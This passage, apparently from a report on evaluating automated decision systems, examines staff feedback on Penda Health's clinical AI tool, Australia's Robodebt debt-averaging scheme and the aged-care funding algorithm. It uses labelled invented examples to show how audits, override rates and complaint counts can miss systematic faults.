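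Either complaint could point to unintended behaviour, because the tool was meant to interrupt only for serious risks, and both are specific enough to test. The survey can't show how often either problem occurred, and 21 of the 57 clinicians with the tool did not respond.

The doctors' ratings give some indirect evidence. Korom and colleagues compared the final colour for each part of a visit with whether the doctors found a meaningful error there.

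| Share of visits with an error | Left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Choosing tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |

For diagnosis and treatment, a red alert was a useful warning, but the raters found no meaningful treatment error in about a third of the visits where treatment was left in red. Some of the clinicians who refused to follow these alerts may have been right, but the left-in-red rate, like an override rate, does not show which ones were.

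For tests, the alert's colour was not clearly related to the errors the raters found. Few visits were left in red for tests, so a modest relation could still exist. But managers should be most reluctant with test alerts to assume that a clinician who leaves one in red is at fault.

Penda told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it compared with their colleagues'. This may have encouraged careful work, but a clinician could also remove some red alerts by changing the wording of a note, much as the foster-care workers changed ratings. Korom and colleagues do not report that anyone did so. They found that the share of visits whose first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and attribute this to learning. Clinicians may have learned to treat patients better, to write notes that triggered fewer red alerts, or both.

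### What 42 staff said about the first version

The most detailed interviews at Penda concern an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when the clinician pressed a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) combines usage logs for that version from February to October 2024 with the views of 42 staff. PATH, a global health organisation, provided the interviewers. Staff were randomly selected from eight of the 16 clinics, which were chosen to include busy and quiet sites, and sites where staff used the tool a lot or a little.

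The team held 25 in-depth interviews and seven "journey mapping" sessions, which followed a consultation step by step from logging in to the patient's follow-up. They also carried out structured observation and discussed the findings with a focus group of 10 clinic managers. (The paper's abstract counts two focus groups, but its methods section describes only one.)

The logs show that clinicians rated 31% of the tool's more than 75,000 responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs-up. Only about 120 were a thumbs-down. In the interviews, staff also valued the tool, but they described regular faults. Four said that it misidentified medicines, and one gave the example of a local cough syrup that it classified as an antibiotic. Others said that it recommended drugs not sold in Kenya, tests their clinics did not usually offer, or treatment that differed from the national guidelines.

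The logs recorded the date, the clinic, the type of advice requested and the rating, but not the advice itself, so they could support only some of what staff said.

| What staff said | What the logs and other records show |
|---|---|
| Short answers save time | Consistent: 61% of requests were for the summary |
| Confidence in the tool grew over time | Consistent: use rose from 4% to 47% of visits, though training and encouragement could also explain this |
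| They used it mainly for difficult cases (some staff) | Untested: the logs did not record difficulty |
| It mislabelled medicines (four staff) | Untested: the logs did not contain the advice |
| It suggested unavailable drugs or tests | Untested, for the same reason |
| Patients did better (one clinician) | Weak support: a patient satisfaction score rose from 73 in February to 78 in September, but was 70 in June |

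The clinician in the last row inferred better health from better satisfaction scores. This study did not measure patients' health, and the later trial found no clear improvement in it.

Staff also disagreed about how the tool affected their time. Nine thought it might lengthen a consultation, while 13 said it saved them from looking for a colleague to ask. Both could be true, because a visit can take longer even if the clinician spends less time walking between rooms. In the trial of the second version, the median visit was about three and a half minutes longer with the tool.

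### How a regular fault can escape an audit

Penda's own quality team had audited the first version by reviewing 100 randomly selected cases. The team scored the advice from 1 to 5, with 1 for harmful advice, including treatment plans unsuitable for the local setting. One case had too little information to score, and the other 99 scored at least 3.

This seems to conflict with what staff told PATH, but the fault may have been too rare for the audit to catch. If 1% of responses contained a particular mistake, a random sample of 99 would miss it about 37% of the time (0.99^99). Across 75,000 responses, the same mistake would appear about 750 times. A fault that depends on one brand of cough syrup could be much rarer overall and still occur almost every time a clinician enters that brand.

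An error rate based on clinicians' final decisions could miss the fault too. A clinician who recognises the syrup will disregard the advice and treat the patient correctly, so the raters will find no error. The fault becomes dangerous only when a newer clinician trusts the advice. The audit of the tool's own advice was more likely to find the fault, but it needed many more cases, or a sample chosen to include the drugs staff had mentioned.

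The thumbs-up ratings were no substitute, because a clinician may approve of a useful answer that contains one obvious mistake, or may not bother to rate a bad one. For the second version, which gave its advice unasked, 5.5% of ratings were negative. This doesn't prove that its advice was worse, because it also had new prompts and a new way of displaying advice.

### What came from watching and what came from asking

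In Thailand, observers could compare the lighting at 11 clinics. A nurse who works in the same room every day cannot make that comparison and might not mention the lighting. Observers at Penda likewise linked a slow computer to advice that arrived after the decision. Some clinicians complained about the slowness in interviews, but a manager might have taken this for an ordinary complaint about IT.

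The cough syrup example came from the interviews. An observer would have noticed the problem only by being present when a clinician entered that brand, reading the response and knowing that the syrup was not an antibiotic. Clinicians also explained in interviews why they did not use the first version. Some asked for help only when a case seemed difficult, so the tool could not catch mistakes in cases they wrongly thought were easy. The second version removes this gap by checking every visit automatically.

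Obong'o and colleagues list structured observation among their methods, but nearly everything they report about the tool's faults comes from what staff said. Their study therefore can't show whether an observer would have seen the same faults.

### How being watched can change the result

People may work differently when someone is watching, which researchers call an observer effect. A Thai nurse with a Google researcher beside her might take more care over each photograph, so the system would reject fewer than on an ordinary day. A Penda clinician being shadowed might read alerts they would otherwise close. In both cases the observer would underestimate the problem.

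The effect is weaker for things that staff don't control, such as the speed of the clinic's internet connection. Repeated visits also help, since people find it hard to keep up unusual behaviour for eight months. Where the software keeps a log, an investigator can also compare days when an observer was present with similar days when none was. If rejections or unheeded alerts rise once the observer has left, the observed days were not typical.

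From March 2025, Penda's managers also used statistics to track how clinicians with the tool responded to it, coached them and showed them how they ranked. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% in this period, compared with 4% in the month before, although the confidence intervals overlap. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that encouraging staff to use the tool matters. But the trial measured the tool together with the coaching and monitoring, so a clinic that installed the software without them should not expect the same result.

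### Evaluators with a stake in the system

Google employees studied Google's software in Thailand. OpenAI paid for the 2025 study at Penda, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the visits. Several of the other researchers worked for Penda.

Such evaluators have the advantage that they can get access to clinics and logs and can have the system changed quickly, as both teams did. Both teams also published some unflattering findings. Google's researchers reported the problem with rejected images, and Korom and colleagues reported the longer visits and the lack of a clear benefit to patients.

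But staff may not want to criticise a tool to their employer or the company that built it. An evaluator who wants the product to succeed may also look for reasons why staff don't use it before asking whether they are right not to. Penda's managers first thought the left-in-red rate was high because clinicians needed persuading. They were partly right, but the shadowing revealed the delay.

Hiding the groups from the raters in the 2025 study protected against favouritism in individual ratings, but not against bias in the choice of what to measure, since a study can count clinicians' errors without counting the tool's.

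Obong'o and colleagues present their independent interviewers as a strength, and staff probably did find it easier to speak to PATH than to Penda. But the study was not fully independent, since two of its authors, Kiptinness and Korom, worked for Penda and had also led the 2025 study. The researchers reduced the risk of self-selection by choosing participants themselves. They claim this removed the risk, but people can still decline an interview or hold back during one.

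The researchers checked their findings with 12 of their interviewees and with the focus group of managers. The interviewees could say whether the researchers had understood them. The managers could confirm how a consultation usually runs, but they were a poor check on anything clinicians preferred not to tell them.

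## Robodebt: staff reports that were correct and not acted on

Penda Health's managers fixed their software once they learned why clinicians were missing its alerts. Staff who worked on Robodebt, an automated debt scheme in Australia, told their managers that it was charging people money they did not owe, but the managers kept it running.

The Department of Human Services, which paid social security benefits under the name Centrelink, ran the scheme known as Robodebt. It began with pilots in 2015 and ended in 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated it and heard 115 witnesses. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's findings, and Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes passages from the later chapters.

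### Dividing a year's pay by 26

By law, a person's benefit for a fortnight depended on what that person had actually earned in that fortnight, so that people got help when they had little or no income. The tax office had less detailed information. Each employer reported a total for the year and a period of employment, which did not have to be more precise than the financial year. According to the Royal Commission's overview, Robodebt turned that total into a debt in five steps:

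1. The software compared the employer's total with the income the person had declared to the department.
2. If the two differed, the department told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, could not document the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the employer's stated period, which was often the whole year.
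4. Wherever this average exceeded what the person could earn before losing benefit, the software assumed an overpayment.
5. The department demanded the money back and added a penalty of 10%.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights of seasonal work. (All sums in this section are in Australian dollars.) She draws benefit in the other 13 fortnights of the year and correctly declares that she has no income in them. Her employer reports $26,000 for the whole year. Suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $200.

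| Invented example, per fortnight | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Income according to averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on her actual income | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | $100 | $100 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $400 |

The software counts $1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. The supposed overpayments come to $5,200, and the penalty raises the debt to $5,720, although she owes nothing.

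Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight of the year. It would also have been accurate for the woman if she had worked 13 fortnights in a row and her employer had reported the exact dates. Averaging therefore produced false debts for people with irregular work and people who moved between work and benefits during the year.

### A scheme judged by its savings

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Staff picked about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer then read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records.

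Robodebt started from a list of 866,857 possible overpayments in three past financial years, and the department wanted people to resolve nearly all of them online without help from staff. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week. The government expected a package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, with most of the savings coming from Robodebt.

The managers in charge measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved, according to passages quoted by Self Employed Australia. The false debt in the example would have added one completed review and $5,720 in apparent savings.

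Only about 40% of the people in the 2015 pilot made contact, so roughly 60% of cases in the full scheme could be expected to end in debts that were based on averaging and therefore probably inaccurate. The department went ahead without properly evaluating the pilot. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

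### What compliance officers reported

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, raised the problem with her supervisor and the department's Compliance Help Desk in early 2016. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) quotes her as writing that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". She described this as taking part in a fraudulent act.

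A year later Taylor wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. The exhibits listed in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Day 19 − Hearing Block 2, 13 December 2022* (2022) include a message from Campbell about the online system and an email headed "Respectful correction to Message from the Secretary 25 Jan 2017". Macdonald dates Taylor's email to February and says Taylor was worried that Campbell was being misled. Taylor told Campbell of "a very dramatic change within the last 18 months" in how staff assessed income and calculated debts. At the time, ministers were telling the public that the system had not changed.

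According to The Canberra Times, no one acted on Taylor's warnings, and she retired in mid-2017. The Northern Daily Leader reports that the Royal Commission found Campbell was repeatedly uninterested in hearing about problems, no matter who raised them. The department kept using averaging for more than two years after Taylor left.

Other staff had noticed the same thing. Riotact (2023) quotes an anonymous submission in which a former employee said that colleagues at the service centre had considered averaging illegal and unfair "from day one". Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions, could tell that something was wrong with the files, but he could not have told an interviewer which rule to change. Bannister, in *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*, reports Baker's evidence that the debts seemed "bizarre or magical" because the explanation the debt team used to provide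 was missing.

In January 2017 another long-serving Centrelink worker took her concerns to a journalist. A summary of her account, quoted by Self Employed Australia, lists five faults:

- The system counted some income twice because it misidentified employers or types of income.
- It included income that should not have counted.
- It miscalculated the benefits people had received.
- It charged the penalty when it should not have.
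- Managers' instructions made it hard for compliance officers to correct errors, and officers could not check results against evidence that people or their employers had already supplied.

The Royal Commission confirmed much of this. It found that failures to match employers' names had duplicated people's earnings, that the system had treated some allowances and payments wrongly, and that nobody seemed to have considered whether the penalty was justified. The last complaint also matches what Taylor had written a year earlier.

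The whistleblower's account was largely correct, but its list of five faults did not include the main problem, which was averaging itself. If the department had fixed all five, the seasonal worker in the example would still have received a bill for $5,200.

### A test that needed only payslips

The department could have tested the staff's claims in a few days by taking some debts based on averaging and recalculating the benefit from the person's actual pay for each fortnight. If Taylor and the whistleblower were right, some of the evidence was already on file. Compliance officers had long had the power to get the rest from employers.

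One false debt would have proved that the rule could produce them, and a small random sample would have been enough to find one. Even if only one averaged debt in five was false, a random sample of 20 would include at least one false debt about 99% of the time. A larger sample could have been used to estimate how often the rule produced false debts, provided it included people who had not replied to the department's letters.

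The department did recalculate some debts, but only when people challenged them. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, set aside some debts because an average alone could not prove what someone had earned. The department then obtained other evidence for those individuals and otherwise ignored the rulings. In 2019, a recipient named Masterton took the department to the Federal Court. Government lawyers told the department that averaging could not accurately show her income. It chose to recalculate her debt from other evidence rather than defend the method in court, hoping that a result of zero would end the case.

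In February 2017 Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, began work on a report about errors in the tax office's data. Macdonald notes that the report was less useful because Data61 received data containing a mistake. But even perfect tax data would not have solved the problem, which arises in the example although the employer's figure of $26,000 is exactly correct.

### Were the false debts unintended?

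Officials chose averaging deliberately, and some colleagues objected before the scheme began. In November 2014 David Mason, an official at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, wrote that the method was "flawed" because the law required fortnightly assessment. His department's lawyers raised similar concerns. In January 2015 his colleague Andrew Whitecross objected that the method was inaccurate and probably unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet that March did not mention averaging and said that how the department assessed income would not change.

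The rule was therefore intended, but that does not mean the false debts were. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the scheme's purpose as identifying and recovering overpayments suspected to result from under-reported income. Collecting $5,720 from someone who was never overpaid does not serve that purpose. The false debts also followed a pattern, since they came from irregular earnings. They were unintended behaviour in the sense that the scheme's stated objective did not call for them, although the people who approved the rule had good reason to expect them.

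Even if the real objective was to save money, the false debts were not part of the design, because the law did not let the department save money by collecting debts that did not exist. That objective would explain why officials tolerated the false debts, which produced savings on paper. The Royal Commission found some evidence for it, concluding that Campbell knew the promised savings depended on averaging.

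Bannister reports that managers told Centrelink staff "over and over" that the system was working as intended. Aircraft designers gave a similar reply when pilots reported surprises, saying that the system had "performed as designed". The managers' claim was true of the division by 26, which the software carried out correctly, but staff were complaining about the resulting debts.

### The department's explanations

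The department said that it used averaging only as a last resort, when someone had been given the chance to provide better information and had not done so, and that the average was then the best evidence available. This argument has some merit, because an agency that could never act without a reply would struggle to recover genuine overpayments, and some of the people the department contacted did owe money. Irregular earnings are difficult to report correctly, so honest mistakes were common. The department had also used averaging before, although only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement.

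However, a missing reply was poor evidence of a debt. The department wrote to former recipients at addresses that could be years out of date. It asked for details of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. People who did reply could also end up with a false debt. The seasonal worker might have logged on and confirmed the figure of $26,000 because it was correct. Nobody would have warned her that the software would then spread it across the year.

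Averaging was not really the last resort either, because under the old procedure an officer would have asked the employer for the missing details.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, investigated the system and concluded in April 2017 that it raised accurate debts "based on the available information". Ministers cited this for years, and it seemed to be the department's best evidence. But it did little to weaken the staff's account, because the Royal Commission found that the two departments had misled the Ombudsman's office about the earlier legal advice and that officials had contributed heavily to his report.

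The department did respond to some criticism. It paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements and introduced a manual check. The Royal Commission saw the check as tacitly confirming some of the staff's concerns, even though the department had dismissed the whistleblower's claims as "incorrect" in its media statement.

### What stopped the reports

Targets gave managers a reason not to want the staff's reports. Throughout 2016, under intense pressure from senior management, the department briefed its minister on record numbers of reviews and the resulting savings. The briefings left out the staff's concerns and the known problems with the system. Any serious response to Taylor would have reduced both figures, which managers were reporting as a success.

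Staff also had to send their reports up a chain of command, and the people they reported to first could not change the rule. A team leader or help desk could answer a question about a case, but Cabinet had approved the scheme. Individual officers had little room to correct its results. A parliamentary report quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2022) describes staff who could not override automated processes. A low override rate at Centrelink would therefore have meant even less than in the Polish job centres, where counsellors could at least change a profile.

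When the whistleblower's claims reached the minister, Alan Tudge, he dictated a response for the journalist in less than 15 minutes, but none of his comments addressed the incorrect debts. The Royal Commission found that he knew the scheme was sending out inaccurate debt notices. Better channels for staff reports would not have been enough, because senior people already had the information and did not act on it.

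Fear discouraged staff from pressing the point. Riotact reported that many who wrote to the Royal Commission withheld their names for fear of repercussions. Jeannie-Marie Blake, a compliance officer who had worked on a pilot, wrote in The Guardian that managers' message to those who objected was to "resign, transfer or comply". Another witness, quoted by The Canberra Times, said that senior officers answered reports of customers' distress with "So sad, too bad". Staff who volunteer evidence may have had worse experiences than most, so these accounts do not show how every team leader behaved, but they come from people in different roles who describe much the same reaction.

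The department also treated each wrong debt as an isolated error. It corrected the cases it lost at the tribunal, but the tribunal's first-level decisions were unpublished, so outsiders could not easily see how many there were or what they had in common. The Royal Commission found that even suicides associated with the scheme led at most to a review of the particular case. Anyone who compared the corrected files could have seen that many of the errors had the same cause. Because the department corrected them one at a time, it could admit that a particular debt was wrong and still defend the rule that had produced it.

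The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended "genuine and receptive" consultation with frontline staff on new programmes, processes for managers to review and answer staff feedback, and time in frontline jobs for senior executives. These proposals are sensible, especially answering feedback, since hotline staff in Allegheny County stopped sending comments when they got no useful reply. But the proposals would probably not have stopped Robodebt while the managers who received the feedback were still judged on savings.

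### Refunds and later proceedings

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady over the same period. The government stopped relying solely on averaging that November. In 2020 it agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off debts totalling $1.751 billion. These figures cover all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. The government cancelled the debts without recalculating each one, so the figures do not show how many of the people owed nothing.

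A class action added $112 million in compensation in 2020. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the government agreed in 2025 to pay a further $475 million. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about $2.4 billion, most of it refunded or cancelled debt. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* says the new payment needed court approval.

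Proceedings against officials have had limited results. The New Daily's *Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report* (2024) reports that a public service inquiry found 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had breached their code of conduct 97 times. The inquiry said some had "lost their objectivity" in their determination to deliver a government priority.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer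 Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made could not be used in a criminal trial. Neither finding concerned how managers had treated reports from frontline staff.

Blake is now asking the Federal Court to consider that treatment. *Robodebt whistleblower alleges workplace mistreatment* (Neilson, 2026) reports her claim that in mid-2016 a team leader told her to carry on with the work, ask for a transfer or find a job outside the public service. She also says that managers checked her work more closely after she gave evidence to the Royal Commission in 2023. The Commonwealth denies ever receiving her concerns about whether the scheme was lawful.

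## Australia's aged care algorithm: assessors against a low complaint rate

Since November 2025, Australia has used an automated system to decide how much help older people receive at home. The staff who object to it are assessors, who visit older people and record what they need. Assessors can't change the result, even when they think it is plainly wrong. For months the government replied that very few people had complained.

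The programme, Support at Home, pays for services such as cleaning, gardening and preparing food. It is meant to let people stay in their homes for longer before they need a nursing home.

### From a home visit to a funding level

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *How aged care needs assessments work* sets out the assessor's part in the process. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile : en Australie, un algorithme fixe les droits des seniors* (2026), a French news report, adds what the software does:

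1. An assessor visits the person, usually at home, asks questions, observes, and looks at medical records if the person agrees.
2. The assessor enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital form with 13 sections that incorporates 11 established health questionnaires.
3. One algorithm uses the answers to set a funding level, and a second sets the person's priority, which affects how long the wait for funding will be.
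4. The assessor and the older person draw up a support plan within the limits of that result.
5. A colleague called the assessment delegate reviews the recommendations and decides whether to approve them.

Ongoing support has eight levels, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) tells older people that "the more care you need, the higher your classification will be". Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* reports that support ranges from $10,731 a year at level 1 to $78,106 at level 8, in Australian dollars. Being classified one level too low can cost someone between $5,300 and $20,000 a year.

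The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the algorithm as rules-based, unlike the Allegheny tool. According to Hindustan Times, the best way to develop the rules would have been to assess a large number of people, record what care they received and see how well they did on it. It found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts estimated how much support each person would need from their assessment answers. Even rules that reproduce these estimates perfectly will be wrong wherever the experts were wrong.

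The same article argues that each of the 11 questionnaires has its own error rate and that the errors compound. They don't necessarily compound, because unrelated errors can partly cancel out when a rule combines several scores. A better reason for concern is that a questionnaire that is good at detecting dementia, for example, may be no use for setting a budget.

### How assessors lost the override

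*What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reports that officials told a Senate hearing the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. The change took effect on 1 November 2025, when Support at Home began. The Senate also heard evidence that nobody had consulted care providers or consumer advocates about it beforehand, according to Aged Care Guide.

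*Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026) includes an internal email of 14 October 2025 with talking points on the override. The department held that a classification had to follow the legal rules, and that the algorithm used what the assessor had recorded.

The assessor's judgement therefore matters a great deal, but only in choosing the answers. If an answer was wrong, the delegate can unlock the finished assessment once so that the assessor can correct it. This doesn't help an assessor who stands by every answer but thinks the funding level is wrong.

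Assessors can change the result only by changing the answers, so an assessor who wants a sick person to get more help has a motive to describe that person as less capable than they are. Wisconsin's caseworkers faced the same temptation. None of the published evidence shows Australian assessors understating people's abilities in this way.

The department has also lost a source of information. Every override would have recorded that a trained assessor disagreed with the algorithm about a particular client. A hundred overrides for people with the same disease would have been hard to miss, even if some assessors were mistaken.

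### What the 2023 trial tested

The department has often cited a large trial of the tool. It ran from 17 April to 28 July 2023, and 22 assessment organisations took part voluntarily. The *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) Live Trial Final Report* (2023), published under the department's former name, the Department of Health and Aged Care, compares the results with six targets.

| Target | Result |
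|---|---|
| 20,000 completed assessments | Exceeded: 22,002 |
| 60% by regional assessment services and 40% by aged care assessment teams | Met or exceeded |
| 30% in rural and remote areas | Met or exceeded |
| 20% with people from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds | Missed |
| 5% with First Nations people | Missed |
| 30% of the assessment teams' cases in hospital | Missed |

The department warned that the sample might not represent older people, particularly these three groups. The rules are meant to cover everyone, but hospital patients, for instance, may have needs that are uncommon among people assessed at home.

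Assessors had plenty of opportunity to comment, through monthly surveys, an online chat group with 968 registered assessors, an email address, fortnightly online meetings and phone calls. The department wanted feedback on the tool's "usability and effectiveness", and effectiveness could have covered whether people got the right amount of help. But the survey results are grouped under headings such as referrals, allied health, home modifications, goal setting and improvements, and no heading concerns funding levels or priority.

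The trial's stated purpose was to collect data to help design the classification system, so assessors were testing a form. They could hardly have reported that a level was wrong before the rules for setting it were final.

Most of the comments were therefore about wording, layout and training. The department counted 140 comments about repetition in the goal-setting section and 130 about the difficulty of testing the memory and thinking of First Nations people and people from other cultures. Another 66 were about a social questionnaire that some clients found confronting, with questions such as "Do you have a definite role in the family and friends". The comments came from several channels, and one assessor may have made many of them.

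A few comments did point to wrong results. Twenty-two were requests for a "not applicable" option in the section on everyday functioning. One example was a blind client who could not complete a clock-drawing task, so the form misrepresented what that person could do. Another 32 were complaints that the help text was too vague about answers such as "with some help" and "completely unable", so two assessors could describe the same person differently without either making a mistake.

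In 2023 these looked like complaints about a form, but they became more serious once fixed rules used each answer to set funding, because a vague answer option could then put someone on the wrong funding level. The department may have corrected some of the problems before the launch. It told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 had also informed changes to the algorithm, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

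The Ombudsman found that these trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, a UA.News summary of a report in The Guardian, adds that government statements had given the impression that the trials and consultations covered the current version. Aged Care Guide reports evidence to the Senate that the algorithm was never trialled before its launch, while the department cites 22,000 trials. Both can be true, because the department trialled the questions on a large scale but not the final rules that turn the answers into a level.

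### What assessors and others have reported

Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) reports that assessors told the trade press the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement. It also mentions hundreds of older people who said the system had downgraded them. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes people whom the tool assessed as needing less support than they already received.

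A lower assessment than before can be correct, since the person may have recovered from an illness or the earlier package may have been too generous. It is stronger evidence of a fault when the person has a disease that only gets worse, and the most specific public complaints concern people like this. Senator Paul Scarr, in *Senate Speech*, described someone with motor neurone disease, which progressively weakens the muscles, who had asked for more support. He raised the case because he worried that assessors could not override the result.

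MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) refers to hundreds of complaints and concerns from assessors, families and advocacy groups. The organisation represents people with motor neurone disease, so it hears mostly from one group and cannot tell how the tool treats everyone else. But a patient organisation is well placed to notice a fault that affects people with one disease, for the same reason that a specialised team in the invented benefits office would notice errors affecting people paid every four weeks.

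Official bodies and care providers have also raised concerns. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits and the way people contribute to costs among several settings that may be undermining the programme's purpose. The submission to the same inquiry from Ageing Australia (2026), which represents providers, has separate sections on access through the tool and on people with complex and exceptional needs. Providers know these clients, but they also earn more when funding levels are higher.

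An ABC television programme brought the subject to a wider audience in August 2026. The World Socialist Web Site's *Australia* (2026), an openly partisan account, took it as evidence that hundreds of thousands of people were getting inadequate packages or waiting too long. These are separate complaints, because if the government funds too few packages, people will wait even if the algorithm assesses everyone correctly.

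Lynda Henderson, who helped design the system, told journalists she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. She objected to how the government used the tool, and an assessor could share that objection while still thinking the tool's questions were good.

Most public evidence from assessors comes through journalists, politicians and organisations, and it seldom includes the answers the assessor entered. Without those answers, nobody outside the department can tell whether a result came from the rules or from what the assessor entered.

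### Wrong answers or wrong rules?

The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports the department's view that an inappropriate result reflects the answers the assessor entered. It also reports that Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that the department had "missed the point".

The department's explanation is plausible. Fixed rules can't correct a wrong answer, and assessors had said in 2023 that the answer options were unclear. According to UA.News, the Ombudsman also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. Some disagreements may therefore come from assessors who filled in the form incorrectly.

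But that finding also weakens the department's position. The department was responsible for the checks, so it cannot know how many of the wrong results came from unqualified assessors. A lack of qualifications also can't explain a case in which two qualified assessors agree on every answer and still think the level is too low.

Suppose an assessor visits a man with a disease that is quickly weakening his muscles. The points and levels below are invented, but the three possible answers resemble those that assessors discussed in the trial.

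| Invented example | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | With some help (1) | Completely unable (2) |
| Dressing | With some help (1) | Completely unable (2) |
| Eating | Without help (0) | With some help (1) |
| Turning over in bed | Without help (0) | With some help (1) |
| Total points | 2 | 6 |
| Funding level | 3 | 7 |

In March every answer is accurate and the software adds them up correctly, but the assessor objects to level 3 because they know the man will need far more by September. If he waits ten months for his funding, the amount he receives in January will be based on what he could do the previous March.

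The assessor considers a longer period than the algorithm covers, whereas the tool in Allegheny County covered a longer period than the hotline supervisors considered. Whether level 3 counts as unintended behaviour depends on whether Support at Home is meant to cover only present needs or also needs that are certain to follow. The real rules may take the diagnosis into account, in which case the motor neurone disease complaints need some other explanation.

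The man can ask for a new assessment in September, but that takes time. The Audit Office reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals.

### Eight hundred requests in 180,000 assessments

In March 2026 the minister for aged care, Sam Rae, insisted that complaints were minimal, citing about 800 requests for review out of 180,000 assessments, or 0.44%. Hindustan Times also reports about 800 requests.

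Aged Care Guide gives the results of 541 reviews.

| Result of the review | Number | Share of all 541 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Only the first two rows are evidence of whether the decision was right. Reviewers reached a conclusion in 224 cases and changed the decision in 132 (59%).

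The minister's critics could cite the 59% and the minister the 0.44%, but neither figure is the share of all assessments that were wrong. The invented example below shows why. It assumes that reviewers finish every case and always decide correctly.

| Invented example | Few wrong results | Many wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Wrong results | 900 (0.5%) | 18,000 (10%) |
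| People with a wrong result who ask for a review | 450 | 450 |
| People with a correct result who ask for a review | 350 | 350 |
| All requests | 800 (0.44%) | 800 (0.44%) |
| Requests that succeed | 56% | 56% |

The system makes 20 times as many mistakes in the second column, but both columns have the same number of review requests and the same success rate. This is because half of the people with a wrong result ask for a review in the first column, compared with one in 40 in the second. The department's figures do not include this share, and the department could not find it by counting requests more carefully.

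Many people with a wrong result probably never ask for a review. They often don't know how the algorithm set their level, and Hindustan Times describes the appeals process as cumbersome and stressful. Many are frail or ill, and some will accept any help they are offered. They may also not know that their own assessor disagreed with the result. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps with such disputes, reported a 50% rise in requests for information and advocacy over three months. This suggests that the formal requests do not capture all the dissatisfaction, although some callers may only have wanted to understand a new programme.

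The people who challenge a decision are not a random sample of everyone assessed. People are more likely to challenge a decision if it is badly wrong or if they have a relative who can help. The 59% is therefore probably far higher than the error rate among all 180,000. Applying it to all of them would give about 106,000 wrong decisions, a figure nobody has claimed. Counting only the 132 changed decisions, which gives an error rate of 0.07%, would be just as mistaken because it assumes that everyone who did not challenge a decision was assessed correctly.

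Reviews are also likely to miss people whose level is too high, because they have no reason to complain. Even a complete record of reviews therefore could not show whether the algorithm is too strict on average or merely inaccurate.

Some of the 215 requests may have been withdrawn because people got what they wanted another way, such as through a corrected assessment, and others because people gave up or died. If many people got what they wanted, the 132 changed decisions understate how often a challenge led to a better result.

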